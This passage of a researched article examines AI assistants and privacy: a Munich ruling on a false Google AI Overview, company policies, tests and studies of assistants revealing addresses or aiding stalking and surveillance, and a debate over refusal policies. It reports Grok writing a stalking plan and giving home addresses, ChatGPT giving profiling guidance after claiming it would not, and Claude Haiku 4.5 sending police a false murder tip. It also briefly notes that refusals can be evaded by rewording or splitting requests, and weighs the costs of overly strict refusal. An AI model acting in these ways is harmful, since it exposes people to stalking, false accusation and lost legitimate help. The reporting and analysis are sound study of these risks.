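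It is also hard to prove that you didn't write something anonymous. An employee accused of running a pseudonymous account can deny it, but a guilty person would deny it too. The platform may know who owns the account but will rarely tell an employer on request. An innocent employee may have to hope for evidence that contradicts the accusation, such as a post the real owner published from abroad while the employee was at work.

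### What the wrongly accused can do

People who want to clear their names can take action against the accuser, the recipient of the accusation or whoever supplied the false information. But the accuser may be anonymous, and the recipient may have broken no law. A German court decision in 2026 made action against the supplier more promising, at least when the information comes from an AI system that a company offers to the public.

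The case concerned the two Munich publishers. According to the marketing news site PPC Land, a search for one publisher's name and the German word for "scam" produced an AI Overview that began with "Yes" and said the company was known for dubious business practices. The overview connected the publishers to firms they had nothing to do with. The first source it cited was a law firm's article that never mentioned either publisher.

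On May 28, 2026, the Munich Regional Court I ordered Google to stop repeating most of these claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. German courts had long treated search engines as intermediaries, which become liable only after someone tells them about an obvious violation. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, explains that the court instead treated the overview as Google's own statement. It gave three main reasons:

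- The overview summarised its sources in its own words and under its own headings, while ordinary search results only list links and excerpts.
- It made claims that appeared in none of the sources.
- The publishers couldn't sue the cited websites over claims those sites had never made, so they would have had no adequate remedy if Google had been treated as an intermediary.

Google argued that people know AI answers can be wrong and can check the links. The court replied that the overview read as a complete answer and gave no hint that it might be unreliable, so readers had little reason to check. It added that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to verify its answers. The court was applying a legal standard for what a speaker must expect of a casual reader, and it didn't measure how many people click the links. The Decoder (2026) notes that Google repeated the argument after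 losing.

The burden of proof also helped the publishers, because Google had to show that factual claims that damaged their reputation were true. Google cited bad customer reviews, but those complained of poor service, whereas the overview had described people being tricked into subscriptions. Security Management reports that the court found AI statements have no free speech protection. PPC Land's more detailed account suggests that the court only gave Google's interest in expression less weight, because the opinion came from an algorithm and the service was mainly commercial.

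Other German courts have been moving in the same direction. Vetrugno lists a Hamburg decision against a chatbot's invented claim, and one in Hamm that may go to the Federal Court of Justice. In 2025, a Frankfurt court accepted that a false overview could make Google liable, but dismissed the case because the overview was not false. Google says it will appeal the Munich ruling, which granted only preliminary relief.

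In May 2025 a US state court in Georgia took a very different view of warnings. It ruled for OpenAI against the radio host Mark Walters, relying partly on the company's notices that its answers could be wrong. ChatGPT had given a journalist a false account of Walters embezzling money from a gun rights group, which the journalist hadn't believed. An accused person's chances in court may therefore depend on the country and on whether the reader believed the answer.

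Even the Munich ruling would help only some of the people in the base-rate example. The publishers could see the false statement because anyone could search for it, but a person named in a stranger's private chat might never learn what the assistant wrote. If the accuser runs an open-weight model on their own computer, the accuser is the only operator to sue.

The remedy was also slow, given that an employer can fire someone in an afternoon. The publishers' lawyer complained on February 2. Google said it couldn't process the emailed complaint and referred the lawyer to an online form. Eight days later a search still produced a similar text, and the order came nearly four months after the first letter. The order bars Google from repeating the claims, but people who already believed them may still believe them.

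The court also refused to ban the claim that the publishers sold subscriptions unethically, because neither overview contained it. The judges found that readers might at most infer it from the text. A dossier could do similar damage by placing true facts side by side, such as an employee's sick leave and a photo from a beach. If it leaves readers to conclude wrongly that the employee faked an illness, a court that follows the Munich reasoning may find no false statement to prohibit.

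## What do AI companies' rules say, and do assistants follow them?

A court can order a company to stop repeating a falsehood only after somebody has found it and sued. AI companies can act earlier by banning certain uses of their products and training assistants to decline certain requests. A usage policy is part of the agreement between company and user, and someone who breaks it may lose their account, but only if the company notices. Guidelines for the model's behaviour affect its answers directly, if the training works.

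### What the companies forbid

OpenAI's usage policies prohibit compromising other people's privacy, which includes collecting, monitoring, profiling or distributing their private or sensitive information without permission. ConductAtlas, a site that keeps records of such terms, reproduces OpenAI's list of things users may never do. They may not build face recognition databases without the consent of the people in them, or use biometric data to identify people remotely in public spaces in real time. They also may not classify people by their social behaviour or personal traits, which rules out profiling them or inferring sensitive attributes.

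Taken literally, that last rule covers much of what the dossier agents did, such as working out that a volunteer had been unfaithful. It would also cover listing strangers by the political opinions in their posts. But OpenAI would have to detect violations to enforce the rule, and a request to summarise somebody's posts looks much the same whether the user is writing a biography or a complaint to an employer.

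OpenAI publishes its rules for the models themselves in the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), which presented the first draft, lists protecting people's privacy among the rules. Under that draft, an assistant should decline to give out private or sensitive information about somebody even if it was available online. It could give a public official's office phone number, but not their personal one.

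When OpenAI later revised the document to encourage open discussion of controversial ideas, it kept a limit on detailed instructions for violating personal privacy, which it mentioned alongside building a bomb. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the October version, also commits to safeguarding "individuals' privacy in their interactions with AI". That wording protects users' own conversations more clearly than it protects the people they ask about.

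Anthropic's usage policy, revised in September 2025, bans tracking a person's location or communications without consent, including by face recognition. It also bans gathering private information, such as non-public contact details, without permission. Claude's constitution, the January 2026 document in which Anthropic explains how its models should behave, leaves more to judgement. Its few absolute prohibitions concern such things as weapons that could kill large numbers of people. Privacy is one of several values, including access to information, that Claude should weigh against one another.

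The constitution also asks Claude to consider how much its answer adds to what is freely available, and to imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message. Imagining those people doesn't settle whether Claude should give out somebody's address, because most of them may want to post a wedding invitation, but a few could use it to do terrible harm.

Google's December 2024 policy on prohibited uses of generative AI bans tracking or monitoring people without their consent, and using personal data or biometrics without legally required consent. It allows exceptions for purposes such as education and science. Meta's policy for its open-weight Llama models bans collecting or inferring private information about people without a legal right to do so, although Meta can't stop someone who runs the model at home from breaking this rule. xAI's terms are vaguer. They include "violating a person's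 privacy" in a list of banned illegal, harmful or abusive activities, according to Dupré's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People*.

These rules differ most over facts that are already public. Under OpenAI's first draft, an assistant should withhold an address even if it is easy to find. Anthropic's example doesn't rule out sharing published contact details, and Google's and Meta's rules rely partly on the law. A rule that depends on the law is weak in the United States, where people-search sites generally don't violate federal privacy law.

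The companies also have an interest in keeping public records open. Sherman, a scholar at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), points out that the major American AI companies have consistently defended a right to train their models on anything "publicly available". That would include government records, which data brokers also copy and sell, eroding the privacy people had when those records were hard to find. He doesn't expect the companies to change their position, because their business depends on it.

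### What the companies measure

Companies publish results from some of their own tests in system cards, or model cards, which describe a new model's abilities and safeguards. OpenAI's August 2025 card for GPT-5 lists personal data as a category of disallowed content and reports how often the model avoided producing such content when testers tried to elicit it. Such scores cover requests that the model should recognise as improper. They don't measure what an agent might reveal after reading 50 web pages for a task that looked harmless.

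OpenAI had recognised that other risk a few months earlier. Its system card for deep research, an agent that writes long reports from web sources, has a section on privacy because the agent could combine scattered details about a person. xAI's card for Grok was less specific in December 2025. It described filters that reject certain classes of harmful requests, but Dupré found that the list didn't include stalking, harassment or looking up personal information.

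### Asking for an address or a phone number

That month the technology site Futurism gave the free web version of Grok the names of 33 people who weren't public figures and asked for their addresses. Dupré reports that Grok immediately gave ten current home addresses, seven outdated ones, and four correct work addresses. For a dozen names it returned somebody else's details, often in a list of people with similar names. It flatly refused only once. These counts add up to 34, so at least one name belongs in two groups.

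Grok therefore found a current home address for 30% of the names. With so few names, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 47%, and the article doesn't explain how Futurism chose the names. Up to 19 answers pointed to a former home or another person, nearly twice as many as gave a current home address, so someone who acted on Grok's first answer could easily have gone to the wrong home.

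Grok also gave out information that nobody had asked for, including phone numbers, email addresses, relatives' addresses and, in one case, the names of several children. Dupré acknowledges that much of this is already for sale on people-search sites. But those sites are crowded and hard to use, while Grok seemed to combine their records with social media profiles, school records and workplace websites. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all declined comparable requests, citing privacy.

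A month later, Sherman asked Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI whether they could provide someone's home address, and all four refused. Because he named nobody, the assistants had nothing to look up, so the question tested only whether they recognised a sensitive subject. They might have behaved differently if he had given a real name and a believable reason.

Sherman then asked Gemini and ChatGPT where else he might find an address. Gemini immediately named specific people-search sites. ChatGPT first described general types of sources and gave more warnings, but it listed ten data brokers when he asked for them. He considers ChatGPT's first answer slightly better because it left the user with one more step. The practical difference is small, since a search engine would give the same information.

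In May 2026, the journalist Matt Novak asked five assistants for his own phone number. Novak (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number* that ChatGPT gave him a number he had used for many years before moving to Australia. It had apparently found the number in a records request he sent to a US government agency in 2016, and it also gave him an old home address from the same document. When he asked for another number in California, it gave him one that belonged to a different Matt Novak.

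Grok refused to give Novak the number, even after he pleaded that it was a matter of life and death. It was also the only assistant to mention that he was asking about himself. Claude refused even when he pretended that Novak had once given him the number and he had forgotten it. Perplexity withheld the number but gave his username on the messaging app Signal. Gemini also refused, and suggested two email addresses that he had made public.

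| Test | Information requested | Who provided it | Who declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dupré, December 2025 | Home addresses of 33 private people | Grok, for some of them | ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, for comparable requests |
| Sherman, January 2026 | The address of an unnamed person | Nobody | ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Meta AI |
| Novak, May 2026 | One journalist's phone number | ChatGPT, with an old number | Grok, Claude, Perplexity, Gemini |

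ChatGPT and Grok had swapped places in less than six months. xAI may have tightened Grok's rules after the bad publicity, or Grok may be more careful about journalists than about people it knows nothing about. An assistant's answers can also vary between attempts, and Novak reports on only one person, so his test doesn't show that ChatGPT had become less careful in general. None of these tests covers the models released in the autumn of 2026, so they are a poor guide to how any particular assistant behaves now.

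Novak doubts that a phone number is as intimate as people now think. Every American city used to distribute a phone book with nearly everyone's name, number and address. But a phone book covered one area and didn't include the relatives, former homes and employers that Grok listed together.

The refusals also protect people better against doxxing than against denunciation. When Gemini and ChatGPT declined to give Sherman a home address, both offered to help him find a business address or an official contact instead. OpenAI's example of the public official likewise treats the office number as safe and the personal number as private. This makes sense if the danger is that someone will turn up at the target's home. But a denouncer usually wants to reach the target's employer, so the alternative an assistant offers may be what the denouncer needs.

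### Asking for advice on how to do it

Some users want instructions or advice rather than a particular fact. For *Elon Musk's Grok Is Providing Extremely Detailed and Creepy Instructions for Stalking*, Dupré asked Grok how a stalker would probably pursue a former partner. Grok wrote a plan in several phases that recommended particular spyware and ended with how the stalker might become violent. ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI declined the same requests, either encouraging the user to seek mental health care or refusing to respond at all.

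Futurism also tried requests that sounded more innocent, since real stalkers are unlikely to say they are stalkers. When asked about running into a classmate by chance, Grok suggested learning her schedule, and it gave more specific advice as it got more details about her. It sent map links to hotels where a famous singer might be staying. When asked about meeting an athlete at his house, Grok said it couldn't help with a visit to his private home, but then gave information about the house and where he lived, and suggested running into him at places he often visited.

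The other assistants also resisted these requests, so describing the same goal in a friendlier way didn't automatically work. But Dupré mentions a case in which the US Justice Department alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged a violent stalker. An assistant can encourage a user without searching for anything, and a user who already knows where the target lives may find encouragement more useful than an address.

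In a larger study, *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026), Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues collected 193 questions about abuse between partners from research papers, Reddit and Quora. Most came from victims or described a victim's situation. The researchers flagged 54 as potentially coming from abusers, including one from somebody who wanted spyware that worked on a particular phone. They put the questions to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, which are now old models, and to Ruth and Aimee, two assistants designed to support victims.

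All four assistants could help abusers. Ruth and Aimee answered two-thirds of the potentially abusive questions, although the US National Domestic Violence Hotline recommends Ruth. It isn't clear whether that means 36 of all 54 such questions or four of the six in a smaller set, on which experts checked these assistants' answers by hand.

The prompts for GPT-4o and Claude described the user as a victim of abuse who was looking for safe technical solutions, which may have made refusals less likely. A victim whose partner has installed spyware can have good reasons to ask how it works, and an assistant that refused to discuss it would be of little use to them. But the assistant can't check whether the person asking is the victim or the abuser. Prakash and colleagues describe the same difficulty with parental control apps, which an abuser can use as spyware if the other person hasn't agreed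 to them.

These older models weren't very good at helping victims either. Experts checked 268 answers to questions that didn't look abusive and found something inaccurate, incomplete or unsafe in 86% of them. When asked about doxxing or intimate images published without consent, the models often failed to mention that victims can ask search engines to remove results.

In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, Hussain (2026) tested a wider range of requests between March and May 2026, using the free ChatGPT website without logging in. The test included 55 plain-language requests for things such as camera network designs, facial recognition software and ways to profile a person, each made in a fresh conversation. A person read every answer and found that ChatGPT gave substantial guidance in 33 cases (60%). An automatic classifier that other researchers use for such tests gave a figure of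 57%, so the result doesn't seem to depend much on whether a person or software judged the answers.

Compliance varied by subject. ChatGPT helped with six of the seven requests about physical surveillance systems, but only two of seven about monitoring people automatically with little human review, and four of 11 about disinformation or censorship. Many of the physical surveillance requests resembled ordinary engineering questions, since shops and cities routinely buy cameras. When asked plainly to profile an individual, ChatGPT described how to work out someone's probable address and daily routine.

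Hussain warns that these percentages apply only to this set of requests and can't be used to estimate how often ChatGPT helps with surveillance in general. The researchers developed the requests partly by trying early versions on ChatGPT, and they judged each final request on a single attempt. The test is also hard to repeat because OpenAI's website no longer shows which version of the model is answering. ChatGPT gave instructions but didn't find a real person. A user would still have had to carry out the advice, some of which might not have worked.

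ChatGPT sometimes helped after saying it wouldn't. When asked about an AI system for suppressing protests, it wrote that it couldn't help identify or profile political dissidents, then described how such a system would identify organisers and map their contacts. A test that only counted answers containing an apology would wrongly record this one as following OpenAI's rules, so tests should examine the whole answer, as Hussain's did.

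### Why a research task can get further than a blunt request

Assistants often refuse a direct request for a home address but may reveal the same address during a longer research task. This is partly because a direct request names the sensitive fact, which makes the request easy to recognise. A company can train a model on many examples of such requests and measure how often it declines them.

A research task can turn up private details that the user didn't ask for. A user preparing for a business meeting, checking a landlord or writing a biography can reasonably ask what is known about a person, and the assistant may find an address or a spouse's name among many other details. To catch these, it would have to check what it found as well as what the user asked for. ChatGPT's source for Novak's address was a government document, and such a document may give a model no sign that one line in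 it is sensitive.

Asking for the same information in a slightly different way can also change the result. Gemini declined to give Novak's phone number, but when he supplied a number that he gives out freely and asked whose it was, Gemini correctly named him. The other assistants wouldn't identify the owner. In both cases the sensitive part is the link between a name and a number, which Douglas considers essential to doxxing. Gemini seems to have treated looking up a name differently from looking up a number, although it may just have recognised that this number was public.

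Agents make the problem harder because they work in many small steps, few of which look like an attempt to expose anyone, as in the tests by Chen and colleagues. Researchers have also got past refusals by rewording requests or splitting them into parts.

But Google's research agent refused every profiling request in the same tests, so a research task doesn't always get further. A company can evidently make an agent that refuses such requests, at least when the user states the goal openly. That agent will also turn away people with good reasons to ask.

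Wen and Li found that a model may withhold a name it has already discovered. Anyone who can read the records of its search may see the name there.

### Details that nobody asked for

Assistants sometimes reveal personal information that no user asked for. In September 2026, Kalie Robins, a mother in Utah, posted a video of herself and one of her two young daughters singing in the car. She hadn't named the child in the video or, she said, in any earlier post on the account. When she looked at the video on Facebook, Meta's AI suggested that she ask who the child was.

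Robins clicked on it to see what would happen. *Mother Horrified When Meta's AI Scours Instagram and Facebook for Invasive Information* (Dupré, 2026) reports that the assistant named both of Robins's daughters. It then suggested asking how old they were and worked out their ages from birthday posts and birth announcements. Much of the information seems to have come from grandparents and other relatives, whose posts went back years. Robins was using her own account, and relatives can limit who sees their posts, so a stranger might have seen less.

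Unlike in the tests with Grok, Robins did not set out to investigate anyone. The assistant suggested the question and then answered it. A refusal policy usually depends on what the user wants, so it may not apply when the product itself suggests looking up a child. Robins also had little control over the sources. She had kept the names off her account but couldn't edit what her relatives had posted over the years.

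People can also suffer from an assistant's answers without knowing why. Novak mentions a software developer in Israel who began getting customer service calls after Gemini gave out his number. The callers presumably just wanted to reach a company, so a policy of refusing requests that show hostile intent would not have protected him.

Agents that act for their users create a further risk because they need personal information to do the job. Associated Press' *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (2026) begins with a man who tried Meta's new AI on a Facebook Marketplace listing for a computer keyboard. An agent dealing with buyers may need the pickup location and the times its user is at home. It then has to choose which of those details to give a stranger, and when.

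An agent can even make a false report by itself. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide during a test in which it carried out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Police criticised the company for taking two months to tell them, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

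### When the company reports the user

AI companies also have to decide when to report users to the police. An 18-year-old in British Columbia discussed plans for mass murder with ChatGPT for months before killing eight people, six of them at a school in Tumbler Ridge, in February 2026. OpenAI later apologised for not notifying the authorities, and the provincial government and victims' families sued it, according to Dominican Republic Post's *The chatbot murder guide* (2026), a reprint of an Al Jazeera article. In August, Anthropic reported a user to San Francisco police over messages that seemed to threaten its chief executive. The man said he had been joking, and the police neither detained nor charged him. A company can know things that a user has told nobody else, but unlike a friend or a wife, it has no personal relationship to lose by reporting the user. Jenin Younes, a civil liberties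 lawyer, takes the danger of mass violence seriously but thinks that forcing companies to monitor conversations for threats would probably go too far. Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, warns that current models can't reliably tell whether somebody means what they write, so a low threshold for reporting could lead a company to flag a novelist working out a murder plot.

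## Which requests should an assistant refuse, and what would refusal achieve?

A refusal policy is the set of rules by which an assistant declines, limits or grants a kind of request. An AI company writing one has to guess what users intend, as it does when it considers reporting a user to the police. Someone who asks where a person works may want to send flowers, deliver court papers or get that person fired, and the wording could be identical. The policy therefore has to be based on what an assistant can observe, such as what kind of fact the user wants or how many people the same account has asked about.

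### Seven rules and what each gets wrong

A company could choose among at least seven rules, or combine several of them:

- Type of information. The assistant withholds home addresses, private phone numbers, the names of unidentified people, and sensitive facts such as convictions or immigration status. Companies can train and test this fairly easily. But an employer's name looks harmless, and it is often what a denouncer needs most.
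- Kind of target. The assistant helps with politicians, officials and companies, but not with private individuals. Many people fall somewhere in between, such as a landlord, or a nurse whose only famous post reached a million readers. With an anonymous account, the assistant can't tell which kind of person it belongs to.
- Lawful purpose. The assistant helps anyone who gives a lawful reason. US law has a similar rule for companies that sell background reports for decisions about jobs, credit or housing, but it also makes lying to get a report a crime. An assistant has only the user's word.
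- Amount compiled. The assistant gives out single facts but won't assemble a dossier. This addresses the danger of combining scattered details. But one fact, such as the name behind an account, can do more damage than 50 others, and a patient user can ask for the facts one at a time.
- Verified professionals. Only journalists, lawyers and licensed investigators who prove their identity get full help. Somebody has to decide who counts as a journalist, and a reporter working secretly under a dictatorship may not dare to register. A press card also doesn't stop anyone from looking up a former partner.
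- Volume per account. The company limits how many people one account can investigate. This could slow down someone like the Georgia activists who challenged thousands of voters, but not an abuser interested in one person.
- Writing, not finding. The assistant helps users report what they have seen or experienced, but won't identify or locate the target for them. People who know their targets keep the ability they always had, while strangers still have to search. The assistant might still polish a malicious lie, though, and a victim who doesn't know who is threatening her gets little help.

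### Why "it is already public" doesn't settle the matter

Users who want to look somebody up can often truthfully say that the information is already public. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum (1998) wrote that many of the most respected works on privacy had excluded or neglected this kind of case, which she called "privacy in public". She quoted the computer scientist Larry Hunter, who predicted in 1985 that the coming revolution would be in analysing information people had already willingly shared. An agent that turns ten years of posts into a dossier fits his prediction.

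Under Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, information should move according to the norms of the setting it comes from. The *Privacy* chapter of the textbook *Bit by Bit* gives the example of health records. Many people wouldn't mind if their doctor shared them with another doctor, but would object if the doctor sold them to a marketing company. The records are the same in both cases, so labelling them "public" or "private" can't explain the difference.

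To describe such a flow of information, the theory specifies five things:

- the subject, meaning the person the information is about
- the sender
- the recipient
- the type of information
- the transmission principle, meaning the terms on which it passes from one to the other, such as in confidence or under a court order

A change in any of the five can break a norm. For example, a county publishes voters' addresses on an electoral roll so that officials, candidates and other citizens can check who is entitled to vote. Suppose an assistant finds a voter's address on the roll and gives it to a stranger who is furious about something the voter posted. The subject and the type of information are the same, but the recipient wants the address for a purpose unrelated to elections. The voter can reasonably object to this use without objecting to the roll.

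The Living Library describes a series of studies of what people expect to happen to information in public records. The researchers concluded that these records, which get little or no privacy protection in the United States, need more careful assessment as agencies put them online. The studies suggest that people don't treat public access as permission for every use, though surveys can't show which expectations the law should protect.

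The theory is less helpful when people disagree about the norm. Some think an employer has no right to know what staff post at the weekend, while others think that anyone who posts racist abuse should expect their employer to hear about it. Norms can also change through habit. If most people start using an assistant to investigate their dates, it may soon seem naive not to. The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis argues in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* that if courts adopted the theory as a legal standard, it would systematically favour corporations that want more personal data. A company might, for example, make an intrusive practice so common that people came to expect it.

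Nissenbaum (2007) presents contextual integrity as a way to evaluate flows of information, not as a complete definition of privacy. Here it is most useful for identifying what has changed between the setting the information came from and the one the user has in mind. It also explains why an assistant might reasonably give two users different answers about the same public record.

### Six requests

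The seven rules give conflicting answers to realistic requests. The table applies each rule alone and assumes that every user is telling the truth.

| Request | Type of information | Kind of target | Lawful purpose | Amount compiled | Verified professionals | Volume per account | Writing, not finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tenant checks a landlord | Help | Unclear | Help | Unclear | Refuse | Help | Help |
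| Someone checks a date for a violent record | Refuse | Refuse | Help | Help | Refuse | Help | Help |
| A journalist wants to identify an officer at a shooting | Refuse | Help | Help | Help | Help | Help | Refuse |
| A victim wants the name of an anonymous harasser | Refuse | Unclear | Help | Help | Refuse | Help | Writing only |
| A user wants the employer of a stranger who posted something hateful | Help | Refuse | Help | Help | Refuse | Help | Writing only |
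| A user wants a neighbour's details for an immigration tip | Refuse | Refuse | Help | Refuse | Refuse | Help | Writing only |

No request gets the same result under all seven rules. All six users can give a lawful reason and each asks about only one person, so the rules on purpose and volume stop none of them. Restricting help to verified professionals turns away everyone except the journalist. The rule on types of information has the oddest results, because it blocks a worried person from learning about a date's convictions but lets a stranger find somebody's employer.

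The tenant's request is the easiest. The tenant is about to pay a deposit and live in the landlord's property, and ownership records, safety violations and lawsuits by earlier tenants all concern the landlord's business. The assistant can leave out the landlord's children and home address, which are unrelated to that business, unless the tenant needs an address for legal papers.

Requests to check whether a date has a violent past are harder to judge, because the information is sensitive but could prevent an assault. Under Clare's Law, people in England and Wales can ask the police whether a partner has a violent past. The police confirm who the partner is and decide whether to disclose anything. An assistant can't do this as reliably. It might find a namesake's conviction, or find nothing and give false reassurance, since many violent people have no conviction. It could reasonably explain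 how to check official records and help the user interpret a result, while withholding the date's address and family details. A rejected admirer could pretend to be checking a date, but would learn much less from this help than from a full dossier.

The journalist has a strong claim to help with identifying the officer, because a police officer who shoots somebody on duty is using public authority. A bystander who filmed the shooting has a similar interest in knowing who fired, so the claim doesn't depend on having a press card. The greater danger is naming the wrong person, as happened after the shooting in Minneapolis. An assistant could help compare the footage with official statements and court filings, and check a name the reporter already has, without guessing a name from a face.

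The harassment victim loses most if the assistant refuses. Cinnamon (2024), in *Interventions for Online Harassment of Journalists*, describes how Bethany Mandel, a conservative Jewish journalist, received 100 tweets a minute after writing about Donald Trump's antisemitic followers. One showed her in a gas chamber. The police asked her why she didn't stop writing things that upset people. Democracy Journal's *Democracy and Technology* reports that police often tell victims to ignore the abuse, even though victims lose jobs, change their names and suffer severe anxiety. Referring such a victim to the police may therefore leave her without help.

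American courts can order a platform to reveal an anonymous user, and many judges first require evidence that the person suing has a real case. That requirement protects critics whom a company wants to silence, but going to court costs money and can take months. An assistant could try to identify the user without a court order, but then no judge would check the claim. Harassers sometimes describe themselves as victims, and about one in ten names that an agent proposed for anonymous accounts was wrong, even in a favourable test. It therefore seems better for an assistant to refuse to guess the name, and to help the victim save evidence, report the accounts and prepare a court application. As a result, some victims will never learn who threatened them.

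An assistant should usually refuse to find the employer of the person who wrote the hateful post, because the user has no connection to that person and the post usually has nothing to do with the employer. An exception is a post that reveals danger at work, such as a nurse boasting about hurting patients. The hospital then needs to know, but the assistant could suggest reporting the post to the nurses' licensing body, which can investigate even if the user doesn't know where the nurse works. A user who only dislikes the post can report it to the platform.

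### Should an assistant judge whether a law is just?

The immigration tip may be true, the neighbour may have broken the law, and the authority wants tips. Whether the assistant should help still seems to depend partly on whether deporting the neighbour would be just.

There are strong reasons not to let the law alone decide which requests an assistant refuses. An assistant that helped with every lawful report would have helped people denounce Jews in Nazi Germany, including the two girls in Frankfurt whom no official register listed as Jewish. Today dozens of countries punish sex between men, and a few allow the death penalty for it. A company that sells the same assistant worldwide can't avoid the issue by following local law, because it would then be accepting each government's judgement.

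There are also good reasons to be wary of letting a company decide which laws its assistant will help enforce. People disagree about immigration in good faith, and voters can remove a government but not an AI company's policy team. An assistant that refused tips about immigrants but helped with tips about tax evaders would look partisan to many users. If people became used to companies making these decisions, a government could also press companies to make the opposite choice.

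The rule that separates writing a tip from finding someone's details avoids some of this conflict. An assistant that won't search for any private person's details for any tip doesn't have to take a position on immigration law. Refusing also doesn't put the user in breach of a duty, since people generally have no obligation to report a neighbour's immigration status. The German court that convicted the soldier's wife in 1949 similarly said that she had no duty to report her husband's remarks. The user can still tell the authorities, who have their own investigators, what they know.

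The rule can't settle whether the assistant should help write the tip, because it treats a letter about an expired visa the same as one that accuses two men of living together in a country where they could be executed. An assistant needs at least a minimal moral standard to tell these apart. It could refuse to help with any report that would expose someone to severe punishment for their religion, sexuality or peaceful opinions. If the report concerns a disputed law in a democracy, it could help users state accurately what they saw, without adding accusations or exaggerating suspicions.

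This compromise will satisfy few people on either side of the immigration debate. People who consider deportation a grave injustice won't want the assistant to write the letter at all, and people who want the law enforced will resent having to find the neighbour's details without help. But when the penalty is severe, wrongly helping does more harm than wrongly refusing, because a refused user can still make the report by phone, while nobody may be able to undo a deportation or an execution.

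### The case for strict refusal

A strict policy would have the assistant decline to identify, locate or profile any private individual, whatever the reason. Users would know what to expect, testers could measure whether the assistant complies, and nobody could get around the rule with a sympathetic story. Many of the volunteers who read dossiers about themselves supported something close to it.

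In an invented example, 1,000 people ask for someone's home address, 995 for harmless reasons and five because they intend to hurt somebody. If a refusal makes each harmless user spend ten minutes finding the address elsewhere, together they lose about 166 hours. Many people would accept that loss to prevent one attack.

The example assumes that harmless users can find the address in ten minutes, but then so can the five who aren't harmless. Refusal protects someone much better when the information is hard to get elsewhere, such as the identity of a pseudonymous critic or an affair pieced together from many sources. Honest users also lose more in those cases, because they have no easy alternative either. A policy that focuses on what is hard to find would therefore achieve more than one that treats every address as equally secret.

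### What strict refusal would cost

Investigative reporters do many of the same things as people who compile lists of enemies. BBC Eye, the BBC's documentary investigations unit, built a system of AI agents called Haystack to study Russian nationalist vigilantes. The largest group, Russkaya Obshina, organises patrols in towns and cities and raids workplaces, shops, nightclubs and hostels. The BBC had already found that the group worked with the authorities to campaign against migrants and opponents of "traditional values". GIJN's *Building a Multi-Agent AI System* adds that the BBC found the group had apparently received funding from foundations run by people close to the Kremlin, and that the group rejected this finding.

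Haystack collected 10,000 posts from more than ten groups and made 55,000 assessments of them, such as whether a post mentioned a raid on migrants or expressed violence against minorities. According to Reuters Institute's *How BBC Eye built a multi-agent AI system*, written by members of the team, the work would otherwise have taken weeks or months. The system produced hundreds of leads, which journalists checked by hand. It also picked up mocking terms for migrant workers, such as "visiting specialist", which Russian experts verified for colleagues who didn't speak the language.

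The team considered letting the agents work more independently, but found that the agents guessed less when a reporter gave instructions at each stage. The article contains no error rate and no controlled comparison with manual work, so readers can't tell exactly how much the system contributed. It also doesn't mention any refusals. The team used the system to study organised groups, so a rule that protects only private individuals would probably have allowed most of the work.

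Some refusal rules might also block legitimate reporting. A reporter looking for vigilantes may need to sort thousands of posts by the political views they express, and vigilantes can use the same method to find migrants and critics. A limit on the number of posts an assistant will sort could have stopped the BBC's project. An exception for verified professionals would probably have covered the BBC, but it might not cover a Russian reporter in hiding or a small exile website.

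A strict policy also turns away people who have permission, such as Lin and colleagues, who investigated only themselves. People have good reason to request a dossier on themselves to see how exposed they are, but an assistant usually can't verify that the user is the dossier's subject.

Refusals by public assistants also don't restrict organisations that have their own tools. In September 2026, Nathaniel Lacsina reported in *This AI can search the web and piece together your life* that Clearview was testing a tool that takes a face match and searches for the person's possible addresses, employers, aliases and associates. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* says that intelligence agencies appear to use AI to make sense of vast amounts of public and private data, and that the UK government, even when it does regulate AI, exempts these agencies from many rules. A strict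 refusal policy could deny protesters help identifying a police officer without stopping the police from identifying protesters.

Giving everyone the same tools wouldn't make their positions equal. A student identified at a protest may lose her visa, while an officer who is identified has an employer, colleagues and lawyers who can help. Limits on governments address this imbalance more directly. Paleka and colleagues warn that without legal limits, AI gives governments and others "unprecedented power" over people's speech and privacy. They point to the "mosaic theory", under which US courts have treated the long-term collection of observable facts, such as a person's movements, as a search under the Fourth Amendment. The amendment restrains the police but not private companies or individuals.

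### Where refused users can go

A user refused by one assistant can try another, download an open-weight model or visit a people-search site. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka measured how long open-weight models took to match the best publicly available closed ones. He took each open-weight model's combined score on many tests and found the date when a closed model first reached that score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

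Open-weight models have been only months behind the best closed models for some time. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when Meta released it in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when it was released in January 2025. Epoch AI, using a different index, found an average gap of four months since January 2026. Both indexes measure general ability, so the gap in the ability to investigate people could be larger or smaller.

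For most tasks in this field, whether open-weight models can already do the task matters more than how far they trail commercial models. If a commercial model becomes able to unmask a certain kind of account in January and an open-weight model can do the same in April, the commercial model's refusals delay some users by three months. After April, anyone who can run the open-weight model can unmask those accounts. This has already happened for some kinds of deanonymization, since open-weight models were among the best performers at identifying people from interviews in Wen and Li's test.

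Running such a model still takes effort. The largest ones need far more memory than an ordinary computer has, and the user must connect the model to a search tool and keep it working through a long task. Many people will instead rent access from a company, which can set its own rules. These obstacles may stop someone who wants a name quickly, though they won't stop an organised group.

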